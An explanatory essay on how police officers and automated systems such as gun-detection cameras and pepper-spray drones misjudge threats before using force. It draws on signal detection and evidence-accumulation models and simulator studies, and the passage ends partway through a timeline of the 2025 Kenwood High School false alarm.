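# Restraint Under Uncertainty in Autonomous Systems Near Lethal Force

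## The decision to use lethal force under uncertainty

Police officers, soldiers and armed guards sometimes have a second or less to decide whether the person in front of them is about to kill someone. They decide on partial evidence, such as a dispatcher's message or the shape of an object in someone's hand, and some of them shoot people who posed no danger. Psychologists and criminologists have long studied that decision. It has recently also become an engineering question, because schools, police departments and armies now use cameras, drones and robots in the process that can lead to force.

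An officer might answer a late-evening call about a man with a gun outside a shop. A man who roughly fits the description stands near the door with his right hand in his jacket pocket. When the officer tells him to show his hands, he quickly pulls his hand out, holding something dark and about as long as a palm. The officer can't tell in the poor light whether it is a phone or a pistol, and has very little time to respond if it is a pistol.

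### Four outcomes and two quantities

The officer can shoot or hold fire, and the object can be a gun or a phone, so the encounter can end in four ways.

| | The object is a gun | The object is a phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer shoots | Correct shot | False alarm |
| The officer holds fire | Miss | Correct hold |

A false alarm is a mistaken judgement that a threat exists, and a miss is a mistaken judgement that none exists. A false alarm can lead to a threat perception failure, in which someone uses force, or nearly uses it, after mistaking a harmless person for a lethal threat. The term covers an officer who mistakes a phone for a gun and fires, as well as one who aims and starts to squeeze the trigger but stops in time.

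The table is a simplification, because a man may pull out a gun to hand it over, and a man with a phone may be dangerous in some other way. The labels also record what was true, not whether the officer was to blame. A court can find a false alarm reasonable given what the officer knew.

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why an officer might shoot the man with the phone. The officer may be unable to tell phones from guns in that light, or may tell them apart fairly well but shoot on even a slight suspicion. These problems need different remedies, but a count of mistaken shots alone cannot show which one occurred.

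In its simplest form the theory turns each glimpse into a single number, *x*, the strength of the evidence for a gun. Phones produce values of *x* scattered around 0 in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Guns produce the same spread around a higher average, *d′* (read "d-prime"). The officer shoots whenever *x* exceeds a cut-off *k*. The share of guns that draw a shot, *H*, and the share of phones that draw one, *F*, are then

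$$H = \Phi(d' - k), \qquad F = \Phi(-k),$$

where Φ(*a*) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution lying below *a*. Writing *z* for the inverse of Φ, a researcher who has observed *H* and *F* can work backwards:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

*d′* measures how well the person tells threat from non-threat. The criterion, *c*, measures how far the person's cut-off for saying "threat" is from the midpoint between the two averages. Zero means no bias, and a negative value means a bias towards shooting.

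The split matters because moving the cut-off trades one error for the other, while a better view can reduce both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *d′* = 2 and *k* = 1. The officer then shoots at 84% of people holding guns and 16% of people holding phones. If a frightening radio message drops *k* to 0.5, those figures rise to 93% and 31%. If instead a torch raises *d′* to 3, with *k* at 1.5, the officer still shoots at 93% of people holding guns, but at only 7% of those holding phones.

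This version of the theory treats the encounter as a single glance. In a real encounter, evidence keeps arriving, and an officer who waits another quarter of a second sees more but has less time to respond if the object is a gun.

The same algebra applies when the observer is a machine. A gun-detection camera has its own *d′* and *k*, and someone working for the vendor or the customer chose that *k*, whether or not they thought of it as a decision about force.

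### What makes a system autonomous

People use "autonomous" for anything from a landmine to a science-fiction soldier, so the word needs a definition. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a deliberately plain base definition. An autonomous system is machine-based and, if it is working properly, can after activation find and carry out steps towards a goal that a person set, without human input at the time. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets in this way. The US Department of Defense similarly counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without an operator, even when an operator can override it.

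In 2017 the British defence ministry used a stricter definition, reserving the term for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no such weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition like this settles a political question by choice of words. Their own definition covers a huge range of devices, and they accept that anyone writing rules must therefore add detail about the particular system. For policing, the broad definition is still more useful because it covers less-lethal force (force meant not to kill, such as pepper spray, though it can still injure or kill). It also applies however sophisticated the machine is, so it would include a crude device that picked its own target and sprayed it.

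A system can also be autonomous in some functions but not others. For example, a police drone may fly itself to an address but have no part in deciding whether anyone there gets hurt.

### Machines near lethal force today

A machine can raise an alarm that sends armed people, inform or advise a person who holds a weapon, deliver force by remote control with a person deciding each use, or select and engage a target unaided. American police already use alarms and machines that inform officers, and they have very rarely used remote-controlled lethal force. No police force has publicly fielded a machine that chooses and attacks a person by itself, though armies have for decades owned weapons that select their own targets.

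Cameras that raise an alarm when they detect a gun are in ordinary use. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) describes schools across the country adopting AI-powered cameras and weapons detectors. The cameras are unarmed, but a false alarm can still lead to someone being held at gunpoint, as when an alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland in 2025 brought armed officers to a student who had been holding a bag of crisps.

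Police agencies send drones ahead of officers to transmit video from fires and armed standoffs (Blad, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, 2026). Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, likens his company's aircraft to "a flying body camera" (DroneXL, *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder*, 2026). These drones provide information, but the officer decides what to do with it. Software that helps aim a weapon would be a larger step. In 2022, Government Fleet reported that engineers at Axon, the company behind the Taser, were developing targeting algorithms to help a remote operator aim a drone-mounted stun weapon. Axon paused the project before the weapon was deployed.

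In 2016 Dallas police became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot, using a remote-controlled one to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper who had killed five officers and injured nine other people (Har and Lauer 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*). San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 in late 2022 to allow robots with explosives where lives were at stake and no alternative remained, but the city reversed itself that same year and banned deadly force by robot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thinks the ban is too narrow and wants rules that also cover drones and less-lethal weapons. Police demand may be weaker than such campaigners fear. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had built specialised claymore mines for ending barricades and that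 departments did not want them.

Axon's Taser drone would also have been remote-controlled, with an authorised operator legally and morally responsible for every use of force. The company announced it within ten days of the May 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Its ethics board had already voted 8–4 against a trial, and nine members resigned, after which Axon stopped work, as MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board members worried that the drone might stun bystanders or be hacked. Within a year, The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reported that the company's founder, Rick Smith, had announced partnerships with drone firms. Axon later bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In November 2026 it agreed to invest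 $1.2 billion in Skydio and become that company's exclusive public-safety distributor in the United States and Canada, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Neither deal shows that Axon is reviving the Taser drone, but the company is much better placed to build one than it was in 2022.

Skydio's position has shifted. Its July 2020 principles, still on its website in June 2026, include the words "We will not put weapons on our drones". In June 2026, Bry said on a podcast that the company had got this wrong and that it was not Skydio's place to tell the military what it may do. He argued that suppliers' limits create adverse selection, restraining only responsible buyers because adversaries ignore them. DroneXL, a trade news site, grants that the problem is real but adds that the argument conveniently frees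 a defence contractor from every constraint on its products. Soldiers have already dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone in tests in Germany, with a human operator releasing them.

Bry was answering a question about the military, so EFF goes too far in taking him to mean that Skydio will not restrict any customer. EFF also objects more broadly that whether American police drones carry weapons depends more on company ethics than on any statute. Bry's change of mind shows that a company can abandon an ethical commitment.

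Campus Guardian Angel, an Austin company that The Philadelphia Inquirer calls Mithril Defense, runs the most developed civilian project. It keeps drones in boxes inside schools. When a teacher presses a panic button or uses an app, a professional pilot in Austin takes control of a drone and tries to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The drones can flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram a person at 60 miles an hour, but nobody has yet flown one against a real shooter. At least nine schools in Florida, Georgia and Colorado were due to have them in 2026. The first to install the system was Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students and planned to have 39 drones. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) described remote pilots standing ready there in October.

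A trained operator chooses these drones' targets and decides when to talk, spray or strike. DroneXL (2026) praised this design because it keeps a person accountable for each action. But the pilot still faces the same problem as the officer outside the shop, and has to judge the scene through a camera on a fast-moving aircraft. Curtis Lavarello, a school-security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a pilot might target a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially if a teacher had raised a false alarm. Another consultant, Michael Dorn, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to locate an attacker who is already moving.

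Military systems that select and engage targets unaided are older than most discussion of the subject suggests. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, along with missile-interception systems and even landmines. All of these are very different from the problem outside the shop. An anti-radiation missile can recognise a transmitter by its signal, and a landmine does not distinguish a soldier from a child.

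### Calibrated restraint

Calibrated restraint means holding back whenever the evidence is too weak for the harm at stake, and being judged on both false alarms and misses. If misses didn't count, the standard would be worthless, because a machine that never acts would score best. A gun detector that is switched off, for example, raises no false alarms but misses every gun. In the notation above, its *k* is infinite, so *F* and *H* are both 0, and its *d′* can't be determined.

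Inaction can also lead to deaths. At Uvalde, a gunman killed 19 students and two teachers, and police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom. The officers had not misperceived the threat, as they would have if they had mistaken a gun for a phone, but a rule of restraint still has to account for deaths from inaction. Justin Marston, who runs Campus Guardian Angel, bases his case on such deaths, saying that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds.

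The evidence a machine needs should therefore rise with the harm it can do. A faint suspicion may justify sending a drone to look but fall far short of justifying pepper gel, let alone explosives. A machine that holds back can still keep filming, move to a better angle or ask a person. Marston described a similar approach to Central Florida Public Media in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025). In Marston's account, the drone sounds a siren and orders the person to drop the gun and lie down, and it uses pepper spray only if the person does not surrender. In principle, this would give a frightened student with a phone a chance to show it.

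It is unknown whether a pilot trying to meet a 15-second target would wait for that, and the present trials may not reveal it. Florida intends to count violent incidents, time the responses and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. Those measures would not show how often a pilot went after the wrong person. EFF observes that the public demonstrations mostly involve flying drones into stationary mannequins, which does not test whether a pilot would mistake a phone for a weapon.

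## How people misjudge threats in simulators and in the field

An officer watching a man take his hand out of his pocket can decide whether to shoot at any point in the tenths of a second the movement takes. Some psychologists therefore describe the decision as evidence accumulation, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Signal detection theory predicts only how often people shoot, while an accumulation model also predicts how quickly they shoot, which helps explain why a mistaken shot happened.

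### The decision as it unfolds

*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) uses a version with four parameters. The first is the start point, β, which measures how far the officer already leans towards shooting or holding fire when the object comes into view, perhaps because of a radio message or the man's manner. It runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the officer leans neither way and higher values mean a lean towards shooting.

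Evidence then arrives as a stream of noisy samples. The drift rate, δ, is their average strength per unit of time. It is positive if the samples on average point to a gun and negative if they point to something harmless, and a clearer view moves it further from zero. The officer decides when the running total reaches one of two boundaries, "shoot" at the top or "don't shoot" at the bottom. The distance between them, α, sets how much evidence the officer needs, so a larger α makes decisions slower and more accurate. The measured response time also includes the time the eye takes to register the object and the finger takes to pull the trigger, which the model combines into a single quantity, the non-decision time.

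In symbols, the running total *X* starts at βα, and over a short interval *dt* it changes by

$$dX = \delta\,dt + dW,$$

where *dW* is random noise with mean zero and variance *dt*. The officer shoots if *X* reaches α before it reaches 0. For any δ other than zero, the probability of that is

$$P(\text{shoot}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2\delta\beta\alpha}}{1 - e^{-2\delta\alpha}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers and time in seconds, that α = 1, β = 0.5, and the drift δ is 2 for guns and −2 for phones. The officer shoots at 88% of people with guns and 12% of people with phones. If a radio message moves β to 0.6, the rates rise to 93% and 19%, and decisions about guns get faster. If instead the phone has a dark, gun-like case that weakens its drift to −1.5, the officer shoots at 18% of people with phones, nearly the same as after the radio message, but still shoots at 88% of people with guns, and no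 faster than before. A researcher could therefore tell which of the two had happened from the speed of the decisions about guns.

Moving the boundaries further apart, to α = 1.5 with the other values unchanged from the first example, cuts mistaken shots to 5% and raises correct ones to 95%. But it also lengthens the average decision from 0.19 to 0.34 seconds, excluding non-decision time.

Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson wanted a model of this kind to explain a puzzle in laboratory research. In the usual task, people see a picture of a man holding something and press a "shoot" or "don't shoot" button. With 630 milliseconds to respond, they shoot unarmed Black targets more often than unarmed White ones. With 850 milliseconds, the difference tends to appear in response times instead, with people taking less time to shoot armed Black targets and more time to choose "don't shoot" for unarmed ones.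 Trained police officers tend to show the second pattern. A change in α, which controls the trade-off between speed and accuracy, can account for the shift.

### The Milwaukee study

In *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator* (2025), Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues applied the model to decisions made in a simulator rather than by pressing buttons in a laboratory. The participants, 659 Milwaukee police officers, used a realistic handgun to respond to up to 32 videos each. The videos lasted 25 seconds on average and showed eight situations that Milwaukee officers had helped devise. In one, a driver stopped at night for a minor traffic offence says he'll get his registration, reaches into the glove box, and pulls out either the registration or a gun, which he fires. The researchers varied whether the suspect was armed or unarmed, Black or White,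 and calm or antagonistic. An antagonistic driver cursed at the officer for making him late for work.

Officers fired in 10,286 trials, 53% of the total. If half the suspects were armed, as in a balanced design, shots at unarmed suspects outnumbered failures to shoot armed ones. Race made a difference in only one condition. Pleskac and colleagues found that officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White suspects when the suspects were not antagonistic. Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025) puts the ratio at about 1.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.0 to 2.0. Officers who shot an unarmed, non-antagonistic suspect also fired more rounds if the suspect was Black, an average of 2.4 compared with 1.6 for White suspects.

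The result, which Pleskac and colleagues call unexpected, is a three-way interaction, meaning that the effect of race depended on both the object and the suspect's behaviour. To check how robust it was, they generated 100 artificial datasets from their own estimates and analysed each one. In 81 of them the 95% interval for the interaction excluded zero, and they concluded that a new study would have a good chance of finding the same thing. But this isn't a replication, because the simulated officers' behaviour was generated from the original estimates. If the original effect was a fluke or an exaggeration, every artificial dataset has the same flaw. The original interval was wide, from 0.37 to 4.09 on the log-odds scale, and only data from new officers and new videos can narrow it convincingly.

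New actors would help too. In most scenes, only one Black actor and one White actor played the calm version. If one of them pulled out his phone faster, or held it more like a pistol, some of that difference could be mistaken for an effect of race. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between suspects and scenes, but it included only twenty actors. Pleskac and colleagues report that suspects' behaviour within particular scenarios may partly explain the race effects.

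The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in officers' behaviour was associated with the officer, the scenario and the suspect. They used intraclass correlations, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how similar responses within a group are.

| | Officer | Scenario | Suspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to shoot | .07 | .19 | .12 |
| Time taken to shoot | .19 | .14 | .11 |
| Whether the officer gripped the gun | .71 | .02 | .00 |

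Decisions to shoot varied more with the scenario than with the officer. This is some evidence against explaining mistaken shootings mainly by a few trigger-happy individuals, but it's easy to overread. With only eight scenarios, the interval for the scenario's share of that variation runs from .05 to .38 and overlaps the officer's, which runs from .04 to .09. The shares also depend on which scenarios and officers are studied. Using eight very similar scenarios would reduce the scenario's share, and recruiting from many departments might increase the officer's.

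Whether an officer took hold of the gun at all depended mostly on personal habit, with no detectable effect of the suspect's race or behaviour (last row of the table). The habit could matter a good deal, because an officer whose hand is already on the gun has less to do before firing.

Pleskac and colleagues had to adapt the accumulation model because an officer who holds fire gives no response to time. They kept the "don't shoot" boundary and treated the time taken to reach it as missing data. They started the clock when the suspect drew the object, so that everything earlier in the video could enter the model through the start point. On this analysis, the race effect was in the drift rate, meaning that officers read the object itself differently in the hands of Black and White suspects. The scenario and the suspect's behaviour changed how far officers already leaned towards shooting.

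The second half of that conclusion is less certain. The data could not support a model in which scenario and suspect affected all four parameters, so the researchers let them affect one parameter at a time and compared the fits, with lower scores being better. For differences between suspects, varying the start point fit clearly better than varying the distance between the boundaries (3,970 against 4,187). For differences between scenarios, it fit only slightly better (5,473 against 5,478). So an officer who hears about an armed robbery may start out leaning towards shooting, or may need less evidence for either decision.

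In *Comparing One-Boundary and Two-Boundary Evidence Accumulation Models for Go/No-Go Processes* (2025), Chen, Fang and colleagues tested 54 cadets in their first week at a police academy, with 40 trials each in a similar simulator. The cadets also made more errors with unarmed Black suspects, but the effect came from an initial lean toward shooting (the model's start point), not from how they read a harmless object. Training and experience may remove the initial lean but leave the misreading. The difference in results may also come from the modelling, since the Milwaukee analysis gave each scenario and suspect a separate start point and Chen and colleagues did not. In their simulations, fitting the wrong type of accumulation model produced spurious race effects in up to half of the datasets.

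An older simulator study, *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016), found the reverse of the Milwaukee result. Officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects, according to the summary in Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Lois James*. The two studies used different departments and videos, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. A post on Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, accepts the Milwaukee finding but criticizes two of the researchers for not mentioning it earlier. The data date from 2017, but the finding did not appear in papers they published in 2019 that played down racial disparities in police shootings. One of those papers has since been retracted.

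### Errors in live scenarios

Videos can't reply to an officer, so some researchers use actors. Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *A Reasonable Officer*, sent 122 serving Canadian officers, one at a time, into a staged flat where a man had been drinking in breach of his probation. The man picked up a knife and held it to his own throat. He eventually threw it on the floor, whatever the officer said. A little later he pulled out a gun and opened fire, and the officer shot back. At that moment a bystander took out a mobile phone, pointed it at the officer and said he was filming. The officers wore belts that gave them an electric shock if the gunman hit them, and their heart rates peaked at about 150 beats a minute.

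Thirty-four officers, or 27.9%, made at least one lethal force error. Nine shot the man while he was threatening only himself, 20 shot the bystander, who was holding a phone, and five did both. About one officer in five therefore shot the bystander. The scenario made good judgement very difficult, because the phone appeared seconds after a gun had gone off in the same simulated room.

Officers with more operational training performed better overall, with average scores rising from 50% among those with basic training to 74% in the tactical teams. But the odds of shooting the man with the knife were 37% higher for each step up an eight-step scale of training, and 12% higher for each extra year of service. Neither training nor service made a detectable difference to the odds of shooting the bystander. Baldwin and colleagues suspect that training had drilled officers to respond to a weapon with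 gunfire, and that experienced officers applied this rule to a suicidal man. This is plausible, but only 14 officers made the error, and the interval for the training effect runs from almost nothing to 88% per step, so I would not expect the finding to hold in every new scenario.

Live scenarios don't always produce so many errors. *Police lethal force errors and stress physiology during video and live evaluation* (2023) followed 187 officers of another Canadian force through their annual requalification, which included three video scenarios and two live ones. Officers chose wrongly in 5.92% of the video decisions and 0.81% of the live ones, although their hearts beat faster in the live scenarios. The video and live scenarios used different stories, so the format alone may not explain the difference in errors. No officer fired in the live scenario that called for restraint, which involved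 a person in a mental health crisis. Compared with the one in five who shot Baldwin's bystander, this result suggests that the script matters at least as much as the format, and that a simulator's error rate reflects the script as well as the officers.

### Anxiety and the ability to stop

Baldwin and colleagues had no calm version of their scenario, so they couldn't say how many of the errors came from stress. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) made that comparison in *Shoot or don't shoot*. Thirty-six police officers faced suspects who appeared suddenly on a screen and either fired or surrendered. A cannon beside the screen shot small plastic bullets at the officers in one condition and was switched off in the other. Officers shot more of the surrendering suspects when the cannon was on. *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment, reports an increase from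 about 12% to about 18%.

The officers' eye movements were much the same in both conditions, so anxiety does not seem to have changed where they looked. Their mistaken shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than their correct ones, too soon for many of them to have waited for a clear view of the hands. The accumulation model produces this pattern when its start point varies between trials, because the trials that start closest to the threshold for shooting yield both the fastest shots and the most mistakes. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues did not fit that model, but they similarly concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected than on what they saw.

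A related experiment, *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, separated seeing from acting more directly. A suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electrified one. When officers had to shoot, they fired earlier at the suspect with the electrified knife. When they only called out when they would shoot, the type of knife made no such difference. It did not change their estimates of distance in either task.

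An officer who has started to squeeze the trigger may still manage to stop, which the basic accumulation model leaves out because it ends at the boundary. Biggs and Pettijohn (2022), in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, measured this ability with several computer tasks, including one in which people must cancel a movement they have already started when they get a signal. Their participants, 62 US Navy personnel according to Tactical Science's *Shooting the Wrong Person*, then went through realistic military shooting scenarios. Participants who were better at stopping shot fewer people they should have spared, even after allowing for marksmanship and the number of rounds fired. Faster responders landed more lethal shots on enemies.

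Stopping and speed thus looked like separate abilities, so it may be possible to improve one without harming the other. But the relationship was modest, with a standardised coefficient of about −0.3, and the study was correlational, so it can't show that practice at stopping would save anyone. Biggs also warns, in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, that laboratory tasks which offer only "go" and "no go" build in assumptions about the use of force. Participants in these tasks can't choose other responses, such as stepping behind a car or asking a question.

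Judging how threatening someone is differs from deciding whether to shoot. In *When the response does not match the threat*, Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony (2021) had people rate how threatening figures looked and, in separate tasks, choose whether to shoot. Posture and the presence of a weapon strongly affected the ratings. The ratings predicted shooting extremely well across all the figures but poorly among the ambiguous ones, where people seemed to fall back on extra rules of their own. The strong overall result probably owes much to easy cases, in which people rate a man aiming a rifle as highly threatening and shoot him, but give an empty-handed man a low rating and hold fire. A threat score that works well on average may therefore be of little use in the cases where mistakes happen.

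### Why officers fire before they are sure

Officers have a strong reason not to wait, because reacting takes time. *Reasonableness and Reaction Time* (Blair, Pollock and colleagues, 2011) summarises earlier experiments with officers in Tempe, Arizona. When officers only had to fire as a light came on, they took 0.31 seconds: 0.23 to process the signal and 0.08 to move the finger. When they had to interpret several rows of lights first, they took 0.56 seconds. Even that small complication led 9% of them to shoot when they should not have and 4% to hold fire when they should have shot.

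Blair and colleagues then staged the confrontation with twenty-four men, most of them experienced tactical officers. Each faced ten "suspects", nearly all of them students without police experience, from ten feet away with his gun already aimed. The suspect held a training pistol pointed at the floor or at his or her own head, and on the officer's command either surrendered or tried to shoot. Both sides fired marking cartridges, and the researchers counted video frames from the first movement of the suspect's gun hand.

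The suspects took 0.38 seconds on average to fire, and the officers 0.39. Of the 159 exchanges that the researchers could time, the suspect fired first in 49%, the officer in 39%, and the two fired together in 12%. The suspects hit the officer about half the time. Officers often failed to fire first even with a gun already on target, because they had to notice the movement, interpret it and choose a response, while the suspect had already chosen. When officers did fire first, their lead was always under 0.2 seconds. With an extra 0.15 seconds of deliberation, the delay added by the wider boundaries in the worked example above, they would not have fired first in most of those exchanges.

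Blair and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect an officer to wait until an armed suspect makes a move. They argue persuasively that their setting was a best case for the officer, with good light, a single suspect and no real danger of death. But every suspect in the experiment visibly had a gun, and four out of five had instructions to use it, while the officer outside the shop doesn't know whether the person has a gun or intends to shoot. The results show how dangerous it is to wait if the other person has decided to shoot, but not how often people who reach into a pocket have decided to do so. An officer needs to know both to judge whether waiting is worth the risk. The danger also depends on standing in the open ten feet away, and it would be different for a machine that nobody minds losing.

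### Which shootings count as errors

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns the right answer beforehand, so researchers need a definition of error. *Beyond false positives* (Taylor, 2019) proposes a typology of police shooting errors based on the psychologist James Reason's definition of an error as a planned action that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. If an officer believes a man is armed, shoots him as he reaches into his pocket and then finds no weapon, the shooting is an error. Knowingly shooting an unarmed man during a struggle is not an error, however a court might judge it, because the outcome matched the officer's intention. If the officer acted out of malice, the shooting is a violation rather than an error.

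Taylor wants these labels so that investigators look for conditions that would lead other officers into the same mistake, as investigators in aviation and medicine do. The two errors in the flat in Baldwin's study show why one label is not enough. Officers who shot the bystander mistook a phone for a gun, while those who shot the man with the knife saw the knife correctly but misjudged what response it called for. Baldwin and colleagues class both errors as misdiagnoses of the situation, but seeing the object more clearly would have helped only with the first.

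The distinction also makes the most readily available field statistic, the number of unarmed people whom police shoot, a flawed measure of threat perception failures. It includes people whom officers shot in a struggle without believing they were armed, and it leaves out people who had a weapon but threatened nobody else. Amadou Diallo, whom New York police killed in 1999, clearly belongs in a count of threat perception failures. Blair and colleagues recount that he resembled a rape suspect and that officers thought he had a weapon, but he was unarmed. How to classify many other cases depends on what the officer believed, and the officer is often the main witness to that.

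In an older field study, the criminologist Michael White examined all 271 police shooting incidents in Philadelphia from 1987 to 1992. According to Blair and colleagues' summary, officers missed in 51% of them, wounded the person in 35% and killed the person in 14%. These figures measure marksmanship, not how many of the incidents began with a mistake. Shooting files also can't show how often an officer looked at a phone, recognised it and held fire.

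### From the simulator to the street

A simulator can supply that missing number, because the researcher knows what was in every hand and records every decision not to shoot. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, as with the cannon. Simulators can reproduce at least the body's response to danger. Heart rates in Baldwin's flat peaked at about 150 beats a minute, compared with about 146 for officers of the same force who drew their guns to make an arrest on duty. Nearly 88% of the officers in the flat reported tunnel vision, as did 79% of 157 officers surveyed after real shootings.

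Performance carries over less well from simulators to the field. Blair's officers hit the suspect in 88% of exchanges, but the hit rate was between 14% and 38% in the studies of real shootings that Baldwin and colleagues cite. If a well-lit classroom makes marksmanship look that much better, it may make judgement look better too. Other features of simulators have the opposite effect. Participants expect trouble, often have no colleague to call on, and may be able to choose only whether to shoot. Simulator mistakes also vary in kind. Officers passed only about 45% of the simulated deadly force encounters described in Tactical Science's *Decision Making Under Fire*.

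The biggest difference is the base rate, the share of cases an officer must judge in which the threat is real. When half the people on the screen are armed, leaning towards "shoot" is a sensible adjustment to the test. Baldwin's force, with more than 16,000 officers, averages 21 shootings a year, about one for every 130,000 incidents. Its officers fire on fewer than 1% of the occasions when they draw or point a gun at someone, so a false alarm rate of one in five plainly does not hold there. Comparisons within a simulator, such as between results with the cannon on and off, are more likely to carry over to the field than the rates themselves, because both conditions share the same artificial mix of guns and phones.

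## How warnings and alerts shape the decision beforehand

Officers on a real call rarely know how often people in that kind of situation are armed, but they have usually heard something about the person they are going to meet. The officer outside the shop is answering a call about a man with a gun, and so expects a gun before the man moves his hand. If the caller was wrong, the officer's expectation is wrong too.

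### A dispatcher's message in the simulator

Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, measured how much a dispatcher's message matters by randomly assigning 306 serving officers to hear different versions of the same radio call. Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the set-up. The officers came from 18 agencies in two American states and had served for 11 years on average. Each stood alone in front of a blank simulator screen with a laser training pistol and heard about a possible trespass by an unfamiliar white man who was walking around a house and looking in the windows.

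A control group of about 100 officers heard nothing more. The rest received an update on the way. Half heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and half that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. The screen then showed a man facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed either a phone, as if to film, or a handgun, as if to shoot.

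| What the officer heard about the man | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
| Nothing about an object | 28% | 100% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% | 100% |

About half the officers saw the phone, so each figure in the middle column is probably based on about 50 people. The 62% therefore has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. The gap between 62% and 28% is still much too large to be explained by chance.

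The warning about a gun produced no extra correct shots, because every officer who saw the gun fired anyway. It may have made some of those shots faster. Taylor noticed, but did not formally test, that officers who had heard about a phone fired much later when a gun came out. Officers beat armed suspects only narrowly in the experiments by Blair and colleagues, so false reassurance could get an officer killed.

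The result looks like a shift in the start point, the officer's initial lean towards shooting. With the invented values from the earlier example (α = 1 and a drift of −2 for phones), the three rates of mistaken shots correspond to start points of about 0.88 after the gun message, 0.69 with no message and 0.36 after the phone message.

Taylor did not fit this model to his data, and it doesn't match his results perfectly. If the drift for guns is 2, officers who start at 0.36 should hold fire on about 22% of guns, but none of them did. The most likely reason is that the model ends at the first decision, while an officer who has decided to hold fire can reconsider if a gun is still pointing at them. That would also explain the late shots. Alternatively, the message may have changed how officers saw the object, making a dark phone look more like a pistol. Detailed response times could help distinguish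 these explanations.

It is reasonable for officers to use what a dispatcher tells them. If the phone and the gun were equally common in every group, the update in the experiment was right only half the time and so carried no information, but the officers couldn't have known this. Real callers who report a gun are presumably right more often than that, and how much more often matters a great deal. Taylor considers it unrealistic to expect dispatchers not to mention a weapon or officers to disregard the warning. He recommends tactics that give officers more time to look.

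Police1 recounts two real shootings, cited by Taylor, that follow the same pattern. In one, officers went to a call about someone brandishing a knife, and the first to arrive soon killed a man who approached with a pen. In the other, police responding to a call about an elderly man with a revolver shot him dead when he pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket. These two cases were chosen because they resemble the experiment, so they can't show how common such deaths are.

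There is also some evidence from ordinary police work that officers tend to keep the label a dispatch centre gives a call. Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes a 2021 finding by the policing researcher Jessica Gillooly about calls involving mental health or public assault. Officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely to code such a call as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so. The finding covers how officers classified incidents, not whether they used force. In an earlier study of how call-takers assess risk, Gillooly (2020) suggested that they should preserve a caller's uncertainty when they pass information on, which might reduce both overestimates and underestimates. This seems sensible but may not be enough. In Taylor's study, the dispatcher said only that the man *appeared* to be holding a gun, and 62% of the officers who then saw a phone still fired.

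### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Software can now start this process without any caller. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells a program that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County in Maryland has connected it to more than 7,000 cameras, or 9,500 by the state Inspector General's count. Omnilert's monitoring staff review what the software flags and forward what they consider credible. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained district safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and only a validated alert should go to the police. Principals and some other staff receive copies of the alerts and cancellations for awareness only.

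On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside with three friends after football practice and eating Doritos. The district gives the following times:

- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert sent an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 pm:** The district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
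- **7:17 pm:** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct.
- **7:23 pm:** The first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

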